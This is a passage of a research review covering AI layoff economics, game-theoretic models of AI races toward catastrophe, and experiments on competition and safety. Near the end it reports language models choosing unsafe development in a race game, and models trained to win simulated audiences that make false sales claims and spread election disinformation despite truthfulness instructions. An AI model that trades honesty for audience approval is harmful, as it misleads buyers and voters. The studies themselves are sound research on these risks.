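The model also has no central bank. When spending falls, a central bank can cut interest rates to encourage borrowing and investment. If this replaced all the missing demand, layoffs would no longer reduce total spending and the trap would disappear. A central bank has less room to cut rates when inflation is a threat. In February, Flight (2026) argued in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* that AI investment, tariffs and lower immigration were making higher inflation more likely. Long-term interest rates then rose by about one percentage point during 2026. Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, estimated that this rise, if it lasted, could reduce American GDP by a total of 0.6 percent, according to IBTimes UK's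 *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026).

### The American labour market in late 2026

Ten months after Dorsey's prediction, there was no sign that most companies were following Block. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The rate of layoffs and dismissals in October was 1 percent of jobs, near a historic low (Irwin 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*), though in a workforce of about 160 million that is still roughly 1.6 million people a month.

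The count is a poor measure of AI's effect, because it depends on the reasons companies choose to give. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps a separate tally, which fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The technology cannot have changed that much from month to month. Both counts also miss jobs that firms stop filling.

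Unfilled jobs may be a larger effect than layoffs. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs. The researchers name AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. Job openings in finance and professional services rose in October, which does not fit a steady collapse in demand for office workers.

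An OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries also found little effect so far. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11 percent of firms that used AI had cut staff in the past year, about the same as the 12 percent of firms that did not. Of the AI users, 39 percent had added staff. Only 9 percent of those that made cuts said AI had played a major part.

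AI has also created work, at least for now. Goldman estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres have risen 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished. Lichtenberg warns against subtracting one of Goldman's figures from the other, because the layoff figure counts announced cuts while the construction figure measures a departure from a trend.

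None of these figures directly tests the model, which concerns lost spending as well as lost jobs. A rough comparison suggests that AI investment has so far outweighed any loss of wages. If AI had caused all 1.5 million missing jobs, and each would have paid $100,000 a year, the lost wages would be $150 billion a year. According to Lichtenberg, American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of GDP. Some of that money goes to foreign suppliers, but shareholders are also spending more at home. Goldman estimates that gains in AI shares added about 0.4 percentage points to consumer spending growth over the past year. Hatzius expects the boost from AI investment to peak in late 2026 or early 2027, after which lost wages would be harder to offset.

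Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a more direct test, which is whether an industry's profits fall during mass layoffs. Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so a fall would be hard to explain without the externality they describe. They expect the effect to be strongest where many firms compete, and accept that job losses have not yet been large or fast enough to show it. They suggest looking at customer support, among other places, and Infobae cites a Goldman estimate that American call-centre employment is already 39 percent below its trend. But call centres could also lose profits because their clients use AI to answer calls themselves. Laid-off call-centre workers mostly cut their spending at other businesses, so a better test would be whether shops and restaurants lose sales in the towns where those workers live.

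## Mathematical models of an AI race with a shared risk of disaster

In the layoff model, competing firms gradually reduce the sales they all depend on. In models of an AI race, the shared loss is instead a single disaster that would ruin every competitor at once. Each competitor gains by moving faster or taking fewer precautions, but doing so raises the risk of disaster for all of them.

### A race to build the first AI

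*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

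A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains se whenever the cut turns a loss into a win. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain, εse/µ, equals the cost, ε/n, which gives:

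s = µ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams that don't know their own or each other's capabilities. Each team chooses a safety level of µ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, µ is the importance of capability relative to safety in winning the race, and e is the enmity between teams. If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With µ and e both at 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, for a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams would choose 0.2, for an 80 percent chance.

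The maximum capability µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When µ is close to 0, all teams are about equally capable, so a small cut in safety can decide the race, and the teams take no precautions. Risk falls as µ rises or as enmity falls.

A team's choice of safety level depends on what it knows about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Weaker teams therefore take more risk. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s and a lead of Δ, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It prefers to lose, with an expected payoff of s(1 − e), as long as the leader's safety is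 no higher than Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it ahead, so at maximum enmity (e = 1) a leader with a lead of 0.3 takes a 70 percent risk of disaster.

These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
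| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams in their model are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Without this information, a team chooses its precautions for the average case, but it cuts them if it learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

Extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster. The one exception is that they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ, the importance of capability, at 10 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

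Each team in this model chooses its safety level only once, so it can't reward a rival's restraint or punish a cut. Such responses could make cooperation last in the repeated game between two loan-screening firms. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could also reach the model's result through a race to the bottom, each cutting safety a little in response to the others.

### Racing or pacing

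*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes if it has not already, never falls as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. If both firms pace, meaning they advance along the threshold at speed g, they face no risk.

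A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Whether they race depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value to the firms as it has under the actual, changing hazard.

| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | Which strategies are equilibria |
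|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get when they both race. If the hazard is smaller than this, racing is worth more to them than pacing. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up growth without its rival slowing down in return.

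Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.9, the value to each firm per unit of its current profit is 0.40 if both pace and about 0.34 if both race. But in an example from Fudenberg and Koh, if the rival kept racing throughout, a firm with a small lead would lose slightly by slowing down until the rival caught up.

Two firms that both start at the threshold can therefore sustain pacing whenever it is better for both. This result is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on each firm seeing and responding to the other's moves immediately. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which favours pacing. Greater danger and more patient firms also favour pacing. But firms that start far above the threshold may keep racing even if they would have paced from a safer position, because they would lose too much growth while waiting for safety research to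 catch up. An agreement is therefore easier to keep if it starts early.

### Why hidden progress hurts pacing

AI companies develop models internally before releasing them. Suppose a firm's new capabilities become visible, and affect profits and risk, only after a lag L. A firm that races secretly can then build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival finds out.

With the figures above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is at most about 0.61 units of time. At that lag, a cheating firm would be earning about 84 percent more than under pacing by the time its rival's response reached the market. A longer lag would make cheating worthwhile even though cheating starts a race. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can be an equilibrium at any lag, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm with a head start. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators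 who track a company's internal work, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag.

In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), cooperation also depends on what firms can see. A firm that stops developing can never restart, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of capability. Competition can still take them further than a monopolist would go. In one example, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of time, while two rivals could continue until about 3.5, when the hazard is nearly twice as high.

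If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped first would fall behind while its rival, unaware of the stop, kept adding to the danger.

The outcome also depends on trust, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. In a version of the model where firms always prefer to stop if their rival does, every equilibrium ends in disaster if suspicion is strong. If suspicion is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race forever. Faster detection can then make the outcome worse, because a firm that would soon learn that its rival had stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile again.

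The 2013 finding that information raises the risk concerns a different kind of information from these results, so the two need not conflict. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and can tell when they need to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn whether a rival is holding back and can hold back in return. Publishing capabilities could therefore do harm in a race where competitors can't respond to each other, but help sustain an agreement where they can.

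### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much each of three incentives contributes to a race. The model covers a "takeoff" that begins with AI able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI better than human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A larger share gets the lab to the end of the takeoff sooner but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. If the labs survive, each has a business of some value, and one also wins a commercial prize. With a one-year head start, a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the prize are 2.5 times as high.

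Delay makes the takeoff safer, so Gan asks how much safer an extra month would have to make it before a lab would accept the wait. For N labs the answer is:

required reduction in hazard = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. With three labs, the required reduction is about 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, the total of the monthly hazards over the takeoff. It has three parts:

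- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, because a lab would rather have its money sooner.
- The shared hazard adds 0.5, because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates.
- The contest for the prize adds 7.5.

A rule that set the same research share for every lab would require a reduction of only 0.25 points. The labs would still discount the future, but together they would bear the whole hazard, and slowing down equally would not change any lab's odds of winning.

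| Case | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, each lab's expected payoff is more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race. But a voluntary promise to follow the rule would fail, because each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff and could gain by choosing a higher one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can sustain pacing because they can start racing as soon as a rival cheats. If only one of Gan's three labs adopted the slow pace, the other two would lower their research share only from 50 percent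 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57 percent.

If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent, because the labs would respond by racing faster. For the same reason, Gan does not expect the race to slow under the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit. If all labs published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the common-rule pace. In practice, labs publish their findings late and leave things out.

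The figures are much less certain than they look. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 7.5 points are therefore the amount the contest would have to contribute to explain the assumed speed.

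The share of the added risk attributed to the contest also depends on which incentive is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91 percent of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule. If labs first count all the danger they create, removing the contest eliminates only 39 percent of the original difference. The order matters because the incentives reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to winning the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference, or 44 percent if the race carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent.

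In another recent model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

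### When the catastrophe cancels out

A negative expected value might seem like a good reason to stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it is not, however large the catastrophe. Two states compete to deploy an AGI worth V. It is safe with probability p, and otherwise costs each state D. Deploying it requires an investment of I. If the leader takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

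leader = pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower = −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. The state prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/p, whatever the size of D.

Suppose the AGI is worth 40, is safe with probability 0.8 and requires an investment of 10, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200 for each state. The expected loss is 18 for the leader and 40 for the follower, so each state would rather lead. If the loss from a catastrophe were 400, the expected losses would be 58 and 80, and leading would still be better by 22. Deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if V is above (I + (1 − p)D)/p, which is 62.5 when D is 200. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here 12.5 to 62.5, the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe widens this region by raising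 the upper threshold, which is 112.5 when D is 400.

Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would slow the race by itself. It could even speed up the race if each state believed its own AI was safer. A state that put its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent would gain an extra 20 from leading if a catastrophe meant a loss of 200, and an extra 40 if the loss were 400.

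Two changes to the payoffs could close the suicide region. One is to require the leader to deposit money that it would forfeit if it deployed an uncertified AGI, so that the danger would no longer cancel out. Tan calculates a deposit of 2D, which no state could afford if D were the cost of global ruin, but smaller deposits would still help. The other is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 44 percent of it would delay deployment until the two states' combined benefit exceeded the cost.

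### When self-interest leads to a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models two states but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Each state either races towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or "pauses" and takes every precaution. A safe win is worth 1, both states lose C in a catastrophe, and in the harshest version a safe loss is worth nothing. Racing against a state that pauses improves the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. If the states are equally capable and the more capable side usually wins, racing raises that chance from 50 percent to about 82 percent.

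With these settings, the paper's formulas give three ranges:

| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.59 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.59 to 8.86 | Pause | Race | Stag hunt |
| Above 8.86 | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

A mutual pause would therefore be stable even if a catastrophe were only twice as bad as a safe win is good, provided each state trusted the other to keep to the pause. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the lower threshold would fall to about 0.81.

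Another possible result of an unequal race is that the leading state pauses while the weaker one races. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both paused, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader's advantage then lets it be careful, while the weaker state has little chance of winning unless it takes the risk.

Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. This evidence suggests that C is moving in the right direction, but it doesn't measure how leaders weigh a catastrophe against a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates.

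### What separates the two results

Tan compares deploying first with following a rival that deploys, and leaves out the case in which both states wait. Adding that case, with a payoff of 0 for each state, changes the meaning of the suicide region. In the example with an AGI worth 40, the game becomes a stag hunt. A state that expects its rival to wait will also wait, because 0 is better than −18, but a state that expects its rival to deploy will try to deploy first, because −18 is better than −40. Above the upper threshold of 62.5, a state would deploy even if its rival waited. If the AGI is worth between 62.5 and 112.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because two states with equal chances of leading would both do better by waiting than by racing. Above 112.5, each of them expects to gain from the race, so there is no trap.

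With this change, a larger catastrophe still does not deter a state that is certain its rival will deploy. But it does raise the upper threshold, which turns some prisoner's dilemmas into stag hunts, where an agreement to wait could hold.

Roussel and colleagues may overstate the benefit of waiting, because a state that "pauses" in their model keeps developing superintelligence carefully and can still win. In a real moratorium neither state would build it, and a state that cheated would win for certain. If each state valued such a moratorium at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing safely, honouring it would be the best reply to a rival that also honoured it only if C were above about 2.33, instead of 1.59. If the rival raced, a state that built nothing would face the same 15 percent risk of catastrophe as one that raced. The risk would then cancel out of the comparison, as in Tan's model,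 and no value of C would make it worth stopping alone.

The two results therefore differ mainly because of these assumptions:

| Assumption | Tan | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Might the rival hold back? | No, it is about to deploy | Yes |
| Can a state that holds back still win? | No | Yes |
| Can a state reduce the danger by holding back alone? | No | Yes, because it might win with a safer system |

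Tan defends the first assumption by saying the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. He contrasts it with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. But the rival is in the same position and would also prefer to wait if it expected the other state to wait. Its deployment is certain only if neither state can credibly promise to wait, so Tan's result is stronger in the last days of a secret race than while states can still inspect each other's work.

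Other writers have compared the AI race to a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma and argue that states that care most about survival should prefer to cooperate. In the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a mutual pause is stable once the chance of doom is above W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom. For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. The harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold, because a state whose rival has paused is in no danger of losing, but it does affect how much the state must trust its rival before it will pause.

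### Harm without a finish line

Most of these races have a defined end. Armstrong's ends with the first AI, Tan's with the first deployment, and Roussel's when one state builds superintelligence. Gan's continues until the end of the takeoff, on the assumption that the danger then stops. In stories like Critch's Production Web, by contrast, companies automate one task after another, and no single step decides the outcome. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) is somewhat closer to these stories because it models the competition between the United States and China as a series of interactions.

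The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* have no finish line either, but their disaster still strikes at a single moment and ends all profits. If people instead lost their influence gradually while the firms stayed profitable, the firms' effective hazard would be zero, which is always below the lower cutoff, so they would race. They would also prefer racing to pacing, so they would not be in a multipolar trap and would have no reason to agree to slow down. The loss of influence could still trap the firms if it eventually hurt them too, for instance by leaving them without customers.

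Firms can prefer to race even when a sudden disaster would be terrible for everyone else. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.4, racing is worth about 4 percent more to each firm than pacing, even though racing makes a disaster certain sooner or later and pacing carries no risk. The firms accept the eventual disaster because, in the example, they heavily discount distant profits. People outside the firms would get none of the extra profit and could lose their lives. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took such losses into account.

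The standards for judging these races often leave out the same people. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' own expected payoff and ignores the benefits to customers and the losses of people with no stake in the labs, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best speed for society. Tan compares the race with the choice of a "social planner", but the planner counts losses to only the two states. In the example where each state would lose 200 in a catastrophe, the planner would deploy an AGI worth more than 112.5. If the rest of the world would lose another 1,000, the AGI would have to be worth more than 362.5.

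A model that treats states as the players covers more people's interests, but only if governments act on their citizens' behalf. Roussel and colleagues point out that a ruling party competing for re-election may favour short-term policies over the country's long-term interest. If governments also came to need their citizens less, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, a state could do well in the race while most of its people lost.

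## Experiments on competition and safety

Race models predict how competitors would behave if each perfectly maximized its own payoff. Recent experiments have observed how people and AI systems actually behave in a simple race and in everyday competition for customers, votes and shared resources.

### A race that punishes only the winner

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players choose at the same time between safe development, which moves their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves it 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. It lasts nine rounds on average, and the players don't know which round will be the last. The company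 ahead at the end wins 100 points. If they tie, each gets 50.

Players also earn points in every round. If both choose safe, each gets 1, and if both choose unsafe, each gets 2. If only one chooses safe, that player gets 0.6 and the other gets 2.4.

Unsafe development risks a setback, which wipes out everything the player has earned in the race, including the prize. The risk equals a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player was unsafe. If the maximum is 60 percent, a player who was unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 percent risk. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback.

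Suppose each player makes the same choice in every round. If r is the maximum risk, the expected payoffs are:

safe against safe = 9 × 1 + 50 = 59

safe against unsafe = 9 × 0.6 = 5.4

unsafe against safe = (1 − r)(9 × 2.4 + 100) = 121.6(1 − r)

unsafe against unsafe = (1 − r)(9 × 2 + 50) = 68(1 − r)

Unsafe play has a higher payoff than safe play against a safe rival when 121.6(1 − r) is greater than 59, or r is below about 0.515. It has a higher payoff against an unsafe rival when 68(1 − r) is greater than 5.4, or r is below about 0.921. When r is below 0.515, unsafe play is the best reply to either choice, so the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe. When r is above 0.921, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between these values, each player does best by matching the other, so both playing safe and both playing unsafe are equilibria.

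Two safe players also earn more than two unsafe ones once 68(1 − r) falls below 59, at a maximum risk of about 0.132. These three thresholds divide the game into four ranges:

| Maximum risk | Best reply to a safe rival | Best reply to an unsafe rival | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.132 | Unsafe | Unsafe | No trap, because both gain from racing |
| 0.132 to 0.515 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
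| 0.515 to 0.921 | Safe | Unsafe | Stag hunt |
| Above 0.921 | Safe | Safe | Both play safe |

The experiment used maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent. With these two fixed strategies, there is no trap at 10 percent, and the players are in a stag hunt at 60 and 90 percent. None of the three is a prisoner's dilemma. At 60 percent, a player should be safe only if the rival is at least 68 percent likely to be safe, while at 90 percent a 3 percent chance is enough.

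Real players can change course during the race, which makes unconditional safety a poor strategy. A player who is unsafe once and safe from then on beats an always-safe rival by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this carries a risk of only 10 percent and earns about 99 points on average instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. With these, playing safe throughout is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 10 and 60 percent, the equilibria still lead to unsafe play, while at 90 percent the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy.

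Copying works at 90 percent partly because losing is safer than winning. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who starts safe and then copies stays half a step behind, never faces a setback and keeps about 17 points. Matching the rival from the start would earn about 7. The losers' safety is a large difference from most theoretical race models, where a disaster ruins them too. The experiment can show how people respond to a rival when carelessness endangers only themselves, but not whether they would hold back to protect others.

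### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. After each round, players saw both sides' moves, earnings, progress and risk. The 100-point prize was worth £2.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. At 10 percent, a treatment the researchers added later, the figure was 64 percent. The researchers had predicted safer play at 90 percent than at 60, and much less trust was needed to justify safe play at the higher risk. A separate test of each person's willingness to gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

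The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just been unsafe. A player who would otherwise have been unsafe half the time would then be unsafe about 70 percent of the time. Players who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safely in a round, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risk. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe round, the pattern disappears or reverses, with players who are ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe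 again.

Copying an opponent's unsafe moves can drive a race to the bottom, but players were also more likely to play safe after their opponent did. If companies behaved like these players, visible restraint by one might encourage restraint in another. The analysis cannot establish this, because a player's choices depend on the whole history of the race and the researchers did not control the opponent's moves.

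The experiment also cannot show that competition made people less careful, because every player had a rival. Testing that would require a group who developed the technology alone, with the same rewards for speed and the same risk. Unlike the players, companies have boards, regulators and reputations, and far more than £2 at stake. A race of about nine rounds is too short for the gradual loss of control in slow catastrophe stories. Each player's risk was also on the screen throughout, whereas in those stories the harm is hard to see until late.

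### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game, each playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

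The models also differed in how they responded to risk. This table shows how often players were unsafe at each maximum risk. Its second row comes from a simulation in which players gradually adopt whichever strategies earn more.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from the second round | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Simulated players who copy successful strategies | 99% | 98% | 2% |
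| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at the 10 percent level and almost never at 90 percent. Since it was unsafe 33 percent of the time on average, it must also have been safe nearly all the time at 60 percent. At each level, it therefore nearly always chose whichever fixed strategy, always safe or always unsafe, earns more when both players use it. GPT-5-nano was nearly always safe, even at 10 percent, where two unsafe players would have earned slightly more.

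People's play varied much more than any one model's. Pham and colleagues grouped the records of the first five rounds by similarity and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three patterns, and nearly all of those from the two Claude models fell into two. If many companies relied on the same model, they might therefore all race or all hold back where human managers would have disagreed.

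Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, with six levels from cautious to risk-seeking. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model that plays safely by default could therefore race recklessly if a company instructed it to.

Adding competitors had no consistent effect on safety. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Theory generally predicts that restraint is harder in larger groups, but these races are a poor test of that prediction because the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

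It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Its choices also depended on how the options were labeled. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with two letters, the story around the game affected the model's play only when a particular letter stood for safe. Some of the seven models may likewise have responded to the word "safe" rather than to the payoffs.

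Another limitation is that the models played only against copies of themselves. A careful model therefore never had to decide whether to stay careful against a reckless rival, which is the choice that matters most in a race to the bottom. Claude Sonnet 5's choices, like people's, depended mainly on the opponent's previous move, so it might have been much less safe against one of the Gemini models.

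### Training models to win an audience

The rules of the race game set how much a player gains by being unsafe. In *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title refers to Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) instead rewarded models for winning and then checked whether they had become less honest.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three settings. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, then commented on each version and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the versions most of them chose. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience would think.

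The measure of success was each trained model's win rate against its untrained version before the simulated audience, so 50 percent means no improvement. GPT-4o assessed harm by comparing each message with its source and flagging false or dangerous content. In a check of 100 examples, human judgements mostly agreed with GPT-4o's, though GPT-4o missed some messages that encouraged unsafe behaviour.

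These are the results for text feedback:

| Setting and model | Win rate after training | Type of harm | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
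| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The share of populist campaign statements, which El and Zou count as a harm, also rose from 26.7 to 29.9 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent for Llama. Social media posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common for both models. The only measure that improved was Llama's disinformation on social media.

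Many of the false claims were small. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. The models made these claims despite instructions to stay truthful.

The percentages in the paper's abstract make the effect look larger and neater than it is. The reported 188.6 percent rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods, and the one that produced the sales gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent. Some of the counts are also very small. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024, with almost no gain in sales.

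The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by life story. Averaged over both models and training methods, populism rose by 19 percent and misrepresentation by 18 percent, much as before. Election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6 percent.

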